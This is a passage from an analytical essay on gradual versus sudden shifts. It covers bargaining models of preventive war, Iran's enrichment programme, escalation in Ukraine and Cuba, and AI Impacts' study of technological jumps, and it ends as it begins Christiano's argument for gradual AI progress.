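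The condition applies to each period separately, so the speed of a rise in power matters as much as its size. A rise from 30% to 80% in one period brings war, but the same rise spread over five periods, ten points at a time, never meets the condition because the rising state can concede enough in each period to avoid war.

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, rewrote Powell's inequality to show that a given shift in power is more likely to cause war when the rising state starts out weaker. A weak enemy is easier to eliminate now, so the declining state is less willing to tolerate its future strength. In the example, a 30-point rise from 30% could happen without war. The same rise from 10% could not, because fighting now is worth 7.2 to the declining state and the best offer is worth 7.12.

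Powell also thinks Fearon's river is less dangerous than it looks, which matters because rivers and hills are common along borders. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough, partly because a one-off loss from war becomes trivial next to a very long future. If war instead destroys a fixed share *d* of everything, the answer depends on who makes the offers. A dissatisfied state that makes them keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Its rival then has no margin, so even a small jump can still bring war. When the state that must give way makes the offers, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1−*d*) to bring war, or 25 points if war destroys a fifth. The limit of 2.2 points therefore applies when the challenger makes the offers.

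A jump in power isn't necessary for war, either. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state may prefer one expensive war to paying for deterrence forever, even if the balance of power never shifts.

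### When nobody knows the odds

In Fearon's model, the challenger takes exactly as much at each step as the defender will accept. A real government has to guess how much that is, as Pakistan did at Kargil, so salami tactics should be a good deal more dangerous in practice.

Powell left uncertainty out on purpose because he thinks it explains too little. His main example is how Britain came to fight Germany. Britain made a series of concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain was much surer of his aims and readier to fight. If ignorance had been the whole problem, learning more should have made war less likely. Powell thinks Hitler wouldn't have pressed Poland that spring if he had known Britain would stand firm, but would still have fought Britain eventually. In November 1937 Hitler had told his commanders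 that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45 and that it had to act by then at the latest. Powell grants that his view of what Hitler would have done is a judgement about events that never happened.

Later work has put uncertainty back in, and the results depend on what the states are uncertain about. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If rivals can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace. If they can't, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone, which is a risk in disputes such as the one over Iran's nuclear programme. The suspicion can be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States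 invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

Hidden weapons make suspicion dangerous, but *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty about the future balance of power can make war less likely. Most models of preventive war assume that states know what that balance will be. Here they have to estimate it from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than the standard models predict. This makes sense because a government that sees its rival's strength surge can't tell from one reading whether the surge will last, so it has some reason to wait rather than fight to prevent a shift that may never come.

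Debs's 2024 paper adds uncertainty about how long each side can fight and how much it is willing to suffer. A much stronger state may then gamble on a single massive attack, hoping that its enemy will collapse and that it will never have to make concessions again. The weaker state fights back, hoping that the stronger one will tire. Debs applies the argument mainly to the Pacific War of 1941–45, but he opens with Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities and most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. This could explain why a state would give up salami tactics that were working. Slicing leaves the victim able to bargain again, and a state that is confident of winning quickly may be unwilling to accept that.

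### Lumps of land and divided governments

Fearon's result also depends on the challenger being able to take territory in pieces as small as it likes. If land can change hands only in whole units, such as islands, even the smallest possible concession permanently shifts the odds of winning a war by a fixed amount. A patient enough defender will refuse it. The border then stays where it is if power is roughly balanced or extremely lopsided, and war breaks out if the imbalance is between those extremes.

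Powell accepts that this can happen but denies that the lumpiness is the real cause. Suppose two states want the same island and one of them would win a war over it 70% of the time. They could draw lots with the same odds, and both would be better off because they would avoid the losses of a war. But the loser would refuse to hand over the island. Lots would work only if someone could enforce the result, as in binding arbitration.

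Both models treat each state as a single actor. Powell found that without this assumption, a government can gain from a war that is a bad deal for its country. For example, a government might control 90% of the nation's resources while in office and 10% if it loses office. It has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime, and victory in a war would raise that chance to 90%. If the country would win 70% of the time and the fighting would destroy a tenth of the disputed territory, war is worth about 0.52 to the government, compared with 0.5 for receiving the entire territory peacefully. The other side could not prevent war with any concession, however carefully it measured the military balance, because the shift in power that matters is the government's better chance of staying in office after a victory.

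## Small steps and large ones in arms competition

The states in Fearon's and Powell's models know how strong their rivals are. Real governments track quantities that are easier to measure, such as a percentage, a missile's range or the number of launchers. These quantities can rise gradually while the underlying capability jumps, or the reverse, and the political response may not match either pattern.

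### Iran's enrichment programme

Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. A 2015 deal with six world powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power stations. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran passed the cap in July 2019. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and has declared no higher level since.

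The step to 20% took more work than the step to 60%, although the step to 60% looks larger on a graph of those percentages. Most of the work of enrichment comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 3.67% means removing about 809 of the others. Reaching 20% means removing another 156, and going from 20% to 90% only 27 more. By commonly published estimates, uranium at around 4% has already had some 70% of the work that weapons-grade material needs. By 20% enrichment the share is about 90%, and by 60% it is about 99%, which leaves only about 1% of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, calls uranium "highly enriched" from 20% upwards (IAEA, 2026).

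The percentage also leaves out how much material Iran has. Analysts therefore estimate breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Building the bomb takes longer.) American officials put it at about a year while the deal held. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress it was about 12 days. After that the figure could not fall much further, so it could reflect little of what happened next.

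Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium then began to grow much faster. It grew by less than 18 kg in the ten weeks to late October 2024, when it stood at 182.3 kg. By February 2025 it was 274.8 kg, and by 17 May it was 408.6 kg, according to IAEA figures in Fortune (2025). The declared enrichment level stayed at 60% throughout. The IAEA's last estimate, from just before the war of June 2025, was 440.9 kg. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* quotes an interview in which Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

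For four years after Iran reached 60% enrichment, other governments responded mainly with sanctions, resolutions and talks. The response escalated sharply in June 2025, though Iran had not reached a new enrichment level. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, according to the agency report printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel said it was acting before Iran could build a bomb, which is the logic of preventive war.

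The strikes also ended the series. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that inspectors still could not locate the 440.9 kg in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, according to Iranian officials, enrichment has stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. If that is true, Iran's capacity to enrich fell in one jump, but nobody outside the country can say what happened to the stock. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump said the purpose was to prevent a bomb. By then outsiders had no current measurement of the programme, and Debs and Monteiro expect states to attack on suspicion in that situation.

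### Why "none" is an easier limit than "a few"

Two enemies would never arrive at a uranium enrichment limit of 3.67% without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed a test of which limits they could reach without it. Several people separately write a rule for the use of nuclear weapons. They can restrict size, targets, numbers or anything else, but they win a prize only if all the rules match. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing rules would find others who had written the same rule, and that the rest would find few or none.

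Enemies at war are in a similar position because they mostly have to infer the rules from each other's behaviour. Schelling concluded that such limits "have to be qualitative and discrete". In *Arms and Influence*, as extracted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he asked why anyone who accepted ten nuclear weapons would stop at ten rather than eleven or twenty, a question that doesn't arise when the limit is no nuclear weapons.

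The line doesn't have to follow a physical difference. A small nuclear bomb can be weaker than a large conventional one, and the land just inside China is much like the land just outside it. Yet during the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China. Schelling (2005) recalled in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their raids would originate in Korea. He thought nationality worked the same way, with a single company of American infantry counting as deeper involvement in a war than $5 billion of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

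Small steps can weaken even a line like this. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told colleagues that they had to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons. Schelling pointed out that someone with that aim might breach the taboo where little was at stake, so that the taboo would be weaker when more was at stake. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, feared that its use would be easier to excuse and would lead people to excuse the use of larger nuclear weapons.

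Iran's programme fits only part of Schelling's argument. Once the negotiated cap was gone, Iran enriched uranium past 20% as well, but its declared level stayed below 90%, the level most people associate with a bomb. In 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to almost 84%, which Iran called unintended. Staying below 90% did not protect Iran. A conspicuous limit keeps the peace only if the other side is content with it, and Israel and the United States were also worried about the stockpile.

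### Kahn's ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn divided escalation into many more steps. His ladder has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted six thresholds on the ladder, including the point where people start to believe that nuclear war might happen, the first real use of nuclear weapons, attacks on an enemy's homeland and attacks on its cities.

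Kahn also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors, in a passage reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. Each floor offers a range of actions of roughly similar seriousness, and the firm barriers lie between floors. He didn't think a crisis had to climb in order. In extracts published by the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded, he says there are "many relatively continuous paths" from a minor crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable.

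Kahn and Schelling agreed that the line between conventional and nuclear war was the clearest one, but they differed slightly on what would happen after someone crossed it. Schelling thought the main inhibition against using nuclear weapons might disappear with the first use. Kahn thought two or three uses would weaken it badly, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely at the second or third use than at the first. Neither view has been tested, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

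### Western arms for Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Western governments repeatedly gave Ukraine weapons or permissions that they had earlier withheld.

| Date | Western step | Russian warning or response |
|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2022 | Anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, then howitzers | Putin threatens unprecedented consequences for anyone who interferes and puts nuclear forces on special alert |
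| June 2022 | The US promises HIMARS rocket launchers (range about 80 km) | Putin threatens new targets if longer-range missiles follow |
| Jan 2023 | Britain, Germany and the US promise tanks | The Kremlin calls this direct involvement |
| May 2023 | Britain supplies Storm Shadow missiles (about 250 km) | The Kremlin promises a military response |
| Oct 2023 | Ukraine first fires American ATACMS missiles (165 km; a 300 km version follows in spring 2024) | Putin calls the delivery a mistake |
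| May 2024 | The US allows strikes just inside Russia, near Kharkiv | Putin says Russia could arm the West's enemies |
| Summer 2024 | The first F-16 fighters arrive | Putin has already said that any foreign airfields they fly from would be legitimate targets |
| Nov 2024 | The US allows ATACMS strikes deeper inside Russia | Russia loosens its stated conditions for nuclear use and fires a new intermediate-range missile, with no nuclear warhead, at Dnipro |
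| Oct 2025 | The US considers Tomahawk missiles (up to 2,500 km) | Putin warns of a new stage of escalation |

These steps were less even in range than they look. Between June 2022 and spring 2024 the missiles' range rose by about 220 km, of which Storm Shadow added 170 km. Russia reacted fairly mildly to Storm Shadow and most dramatically in November 2024, when only the permission to use the missiles had changed. That fits Schelling's view that adversaries respond more to the crossing of a line than to the quantity of force, although the narrower permission in May had already allowed strikes across the same border.

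On one reading, small steps kept the war from spreading. Stein's *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes American policy as "learning by doing". President Biden wanted to help Ukraine without starting a war between NATO and Russia, but nobody knew where Putin's limit lay, so the United States took small steps and waited to see how he responded. In Schelling's example, the United States would be the child getting into the water little by little, and Putin the parent. In September 2024 Putin said that letting Ukraine fire longer-range Western missiles into Russia would put NATO at war with Russia. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) called the threat more explicit than earlier ones but unconvincing unless Putin himself escalated. Two months later the United States gave Ukraine permission, and no war between NATO and Russia followed.

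The other reading is that the steps gave Russia time to adapt. Vandenbroeck's *The Real Risks of Escalation in Ukraine* summarises the critics' charge that Biden's caution held back large, early deliveries that might have changed the war. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* goes further and argues that adjusting aid to avoid provoking the Kremlin makes conflict more likely. Russia certainly adapted. Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, says in Dagens' *Ukraine doesn't need Trump's Tomahawks* (2026) that it moved its depots and other assets further back to escape HIMARS, though this made its logistics harder. Even before the permission of November 2024, American officials said that Russia had moved most of its glide-bomb aircraft out of ATACMS range.

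The second reading has better direct evidence, because observers could see the depots and aircraft move. That evidence shows that slow delivery had a drawback, but not whether fast delivery would have been safe. The absence of a wider war is weak evidence for the first reading, since Russia may never have intended to attack NATO over arms deliveries. Some of the delay came from practical needs, such as training pilots to fly the F-16, rather than from caution.

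NATO governments kept to one of Schelling's lines by sending equipment but no combat units. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* recounts how NATO leaders rejected a no-fly zone in 2022. Enforcing one could have meant NATO pilots shooting at Russian aircraft. Putin has since tried to redraw the line by arguing that Ukraine could not use Tomahawks without American personnel, so supplying them would be a "qualitatively new stage of escalation", as quoted in TRT World's *Tomahawk supply to Ukraine would destroy Russia-US relationship*. In effect, he was counting equipment as manpower. The distinction has blurred. TRT World's *Russia strikes Ukrainian energy infrastructure, downs 72 drones, RIA reports* cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that American intelligence had for months helped Ukraine plan the routes and timing of drone strikes on Russian energy sites.

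Russia brought another country's troops into the war in autumn 2024, when North Korean soldiers joined the fighting in its Kursk region. American officials described the US decision that November to let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia as partly a response to this.

By 2026 Western arms deliveries had become a poor guide to what Ukraine could do. The United States had stopped directly funding new weapons for it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany, UK push back after US criticizes Ukraine's deep strikes into Russia*, and had not sent Tomahawks. Yet Fakti.bg's *Ukraine has expanded its long-range strikes deep inside Russia* (2026) counts nearly 500 Ukrainian strikes on targets more than 500 km away between January and 20 November, more than in the first four years of the war combined. Ukraine increasingly used drones and missiles of its own design. Elbridge Colby,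 a senior Pentagon official, said in November that the strikes had neither slowed Russia's advance nor brought the war closer to an end, but the German and British defence ministers disputed this. Russia has answered with mass attacks on Ukraine's energy system, but it has made such attacks since 2022, so it is hard to tie them to any one step.

### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, along with about 40,000 troops. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, planned to announce the missiles in November, when they would be ready. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

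The Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962 was an attempted fait accompli, but far too large to be a slice. It depended on secrecy until the missiles were ready, because reversing it after that would have meant attacking an armed nuclear force. Early discovery gave Kennedy a less violent option, since a blockade could stop further deliveries and leave the next decision to Khrushchev. The margin was small, as the CIA judged that the medium-range missiles were already operational when Khrushchev gave way.

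The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles at home that could reach the United States, so those in Cuba might have roughly doubled the number. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, still thought they made little difference to the military balance, because the American arsenal was so much larger. The missiles mattered more because they crossed a line Kennedy had drawn than because of their military effect. In September he had publicly accepted the air-defence missiles already in Cuba but warned that offensive ones would raise the gravest issues. On 16 October he told his advisers that perhaps he should have said the United States didn't care, but since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

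This supports Schelling's view that a line can matter more than the amount of force behind it. But the shipments were already under way when Kennedy gave his warning, so it came too late to deter the decision to send them.

The Cuban missile crisis is harder to use as evidence for Kahn's ladder, because the two sides didn't climb it in order. Kennedy announced a blockade, which is closest to rung 20, two days before American bombers went on high alert, which resembles rung 11. Kahn allowed for such irregular paths. The crisis also can't serve as an independent test of his scheme, because he was writing three years after it and, according to Prospect, its outcome had suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

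The ladder also works best if governments choose each step. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticised Kahn and his contemporaries for relying on rational choice, since leaders might not choose rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In Cuba, governments lost some control well before that point. On 27 October, Soviet officers on the island shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without Moscow's approval.

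## Jumps in the history of technology

Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles also appear on the most complete available list of sudden technological advances, which AI Impacts compiled between 2015 and 2021 to find out how often such jumps occur.

### How the researchers chose and measured trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden jumps in technology through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and by searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. For each case they took up, the researchers looked for historical data on quantities it might have changed. If someone told them that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger, they might look for data on the strength of hooks or on how many fish a hook could catch. They left out contrived measures, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to a colleague's street. By December 2019 they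 had still not finished with around fifty of the suggestions. The published results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers extrapolated from earlier data, assuming that growth was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaning towards exponential in doubtful cases. They took the past rate as the average between the first and last points of a stretch of data, which did not have to start at the beginning. If a quantity was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a 1992 reading with the trend since 1967. They then converted any excess over the expected value into years ahead of trend.

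AI Impacts counted any jump of at least ten years, and called it large if it was at least 100 years. It also recorded whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, many different lines fit them, so a new point some way off the best guess is unsurprising. One researcher judged robustness without a formal test, and most of the jumps did not qualify. Of the 88 jumps found, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both.

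### The atomic bomb, measured two ways

Chemists rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to do the same work as a given weight of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 times as effective as TNT over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times.

If the old trend was exponential, it doubled twice in a thousand years, or once every 500. If it was linear, it rose by 0.0015 a year. The time each trend would have taken to get from 2 to 4,500 is

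$$500\times\log_2\frac{4500}{2}\approx 5{,}600\ \text{years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{4500-2}{0.0015}\approx 3{,}000{,}000\ \text{years}$$

The published figure, in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, is about 7,000 years on an exponential trend. Rounding explains much of the gap between this and 5,600. The group's data run from about the year 800 to 1942, and using that span instead of an even thousand years gives about 6,400. According to the group, a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than three thousand years. If the round numbers are even roughly right, the figure for the linear trend is far higher than that.

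There was clearly a jump, though its size in years is very uncertain. No reasonable line through the earlier explosives comes anywhere near 4,500 in 1945, because they all released chemical energy and the bomb released nuclear energy. Chemists would probably never have matched the bomb, so the figure of 7,000 years is not a forecast of when they would have.

The atomic bomb brought a jump in explosive power, followed by faster progress than before, at least for the next 15 years. By 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*), up from 4,500 times in 1945. That is about ten doublings, or one every 18 months.

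### Ten events a century or more ahead of trend

Ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust, because some events broke records on more than one measure. The sizes below come from AI Impacts.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
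| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | The same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
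| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps were in speed across the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle could not set a record until it had the range to cross. The jumps also vary widely in importance. The 1858 cable, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words and stopped working after about a month.

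### The Great Eastern

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. It was 211 metres long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in weight. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it based the trend on the Royal Navy's largest warships. This was a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's biggest ship was only about 4% larger than the biggest of those warships.

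But the warships hadn't been growing exponentially. Their percentage growth was itself speeding up, and a hyperbola fits them better:

$$\text{tonnage}=\left(\frac{1}{c\times\text{year}+d}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve's tonnage becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of this curve.

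The ship could hardly have been further ahead of the trend. If the trend leads to ships of unlimited size by 1869, a ship launched in 1858 can't be much more than 11 years early, however big it is. Its small lead is therefore weak evidence that it was unremarkable. The hyperbola also soon failed as a forecast, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899, or one with a greater internal volume until 1901.

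In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the researcher Nuño Sempere put the *Great Eastern*'s jump in passenger ship length at about 41 years. This is the time other shipbuilders took to catch up, rather than the time the old trend would have needed to reach the same length. The ship was also less exceptional in length than in volume, as it was not quite twice as long as the ships before it.

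The ship was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds, and in 1864 they sold it to a company that used it to lay cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866. AI Impacts attributes its size to some mixture of innovation and poor financial decisions.

Shipbuilders went back to smaller ships for four decades, whereas after a true jump they would have carried on from this new level. A graph of records hides this because a record never falls, so one freak object looks the same as a lasting advance. Pyramids followed a similar pattern over a longer period. In the data Grace used, structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Then, within about a century, Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5 metres and a later one reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

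### Superconductors above 30 kelvin

Mercury, the first superconductor discovered, superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists gradually found materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but the record was still below 30 kelvin at the start of 1986, and the accepted theory seemed to put the limit at about 30. That year researchers discovered a ceramic that superconducts at 35 kelvin. The discovery came 26 years earlier than the trend predicted, but it was even more surprising given the theory.

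YBCO, a related ceramic, reached 93 kelvin in 1987. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives the 140 years published in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020).

Unlike the *Great Eastern*, YBCO had successors straight away. Another material reached 105 kelvin in the same year, and the record stood at around 125 by 1988 and had passed 130 by 1993. Most of the rise between 1987 and 1993 came in the first year or so, which makes it look more like a burst of discovery than a new steady trend. AI Impacts reports a faster average rate after 1987, 5.7 kelvin a year, but an average doesn't show how unevenly the rise was spread.

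### How often jumps happen

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or roughly a one in ten chance in any century. Yet these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, so someone who always predicted no jump would miss that share of the progress despite being right in almost every year.

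AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally. Most cases were included because somebody thought they looked abrupt, and the researchers then picked measures that seemed likely to show a jump. On the other hand, the data for some trends cover only a short period, so earlier or later jumps could be missing. The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. Pooling all years of all trends gives only about 0.02%, because some trends go back thousands of years with very few readings.

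The counts changed as the researchers revised their data. An apparently earlier version of the page has 68 jumps, 37 of them large, in 17 trends. The April 2020 version has 88 jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 trends, and AI Impacts kept those totals in a March 2021 revision. The list of ten events is probably more stable. Grace wrote that further checking might well change one or two of them, but that she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

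Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't thinking about jumps. After reading up on each one, he thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps, which makes 4 in 50, or 8%.

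A reply to Sempere's post allows a rough check on that guess. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his 50 technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big jumps. It had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in seven is a little more than one in three, and would imply about 5 jumps among the 50 technologies. The sample is tiny, and Sempere's method depends heavily on his own impressions, but the fall from 32% to around 10% is what one would expect after removing most of the selection.

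The jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Twenty trends had a jump of some size, so the relevant fraction for someone who has just seen a jump is 14 out of 20. Grace suggests that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

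Some of that overlap comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a quantity has been growing by one unit a year, and its growth rate rises to three units a year just after a reading. If the next reading comes ten years later, the quantity will be up by 30 units instead of 10, and the method will record a jump of 20 years of progress at the old rate, even though only the growth rate changed suddenly.

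### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Some celebrated inventions left no clear jump in the data. AI Impacts studied penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. American deaths from syphilis fell a great deal around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. The previous treatment, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well on patients who took it. But it was much more unpleasant, so penicillin probably helped most by getting more people to accept treatment.

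Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed the seeds from cotton, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount one worker could clean in a day. The researchers did not trust the data enough to call this jump robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far bigger jumps, of over a thousand years each, but perhaps only because records of earlier machines are missing. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued on much the same path afterward. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

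The investigation found no jump of ten years in chess, where Grace describes progress as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables also grew fairly smoothly. The evidence against a jump is weaker for the cotton gin than for any of these, because the data are so poor that the investigation could easily have missed a real one.

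### Why costs fall more smoothly

Researchers who study the costs of technologies, rather than records, have mostly found trends steady enough to forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to some past date and comparing the result with what happened next. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

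A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, performed nearly as well. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error typically grows by 2.5% per year of forecasting horizon, so the errors themselves grow faster the further ahead one forecasts.

The two laws give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every four years. Then the cost falls by 20% every four years, which either law will predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction and similar in size.

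Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies and treated cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* the average yearly change and *n* a random shock. A shock changes the level for good and the old rate carries on from there, so each shock is a small jump. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost, not from a line through the whole history, and extend it at the average past rate. The shocks add up over time, and the average rate is itself only an estimate. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is

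$$K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where *K* is the typical size of a shock. With shocks of about 10% and five past changes to learn from, the error is 0.11 after one year, 0.32 after five and 1.0 after twenty. Since *y* is a logarithm, an error of 1.0 means that the forecast cost is wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

The actual errors fitted this pattern well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some momentum, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Their data contain several clear breaks, but they concluded that these are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Using the record of the other technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

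Cost trends do sometimes change. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and formulas tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching payloads into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but a test for breaks suggests that since 2010 it has fallen more with each doubling of cumulative output than it did before.

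None of these cost studies counted jumps in AI Impacts' sense, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 32%. Average costs across an industry probably still change more smoothly than records, because an average covers many producers. If a factory with 5% of an industry's output halves its costs, the lowest cost in the industry falls by half at once, while the average falls by only 2.5%. The average keeps falling as other factories copy the method, which may take years.

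The builder of a record-breaking object can also sacrifice everything else for the record. Brunel built a ship too big for its trade, and the German army accepted a small shell and poor accuracy so that the Paris Gun could reach Paris. Makers have less room to do this when the measure is cost, because whatever they spend to improve one feature counts toward the total.

AI Impacts' own data support this. Features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, made up 16 of the 38 trends but produced 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither large. Even the atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives at first. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. The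 comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the rest of a conventional bomb.

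## Should progress be expected to be gradual?

Large, clear jumps are uncommon in the history of technology, even in a sample that researchers picked for looking abrupt, and there is a general argument for why they should be. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The reasoning would apply to almost any technology, and it has four steps:

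1. Before anyone can make a very good version of something, someone can make a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse version is already worth nearly as much.
3. People therefore build it as soon as they can.
4. So a graph of what the technology achieves rises smoothly.

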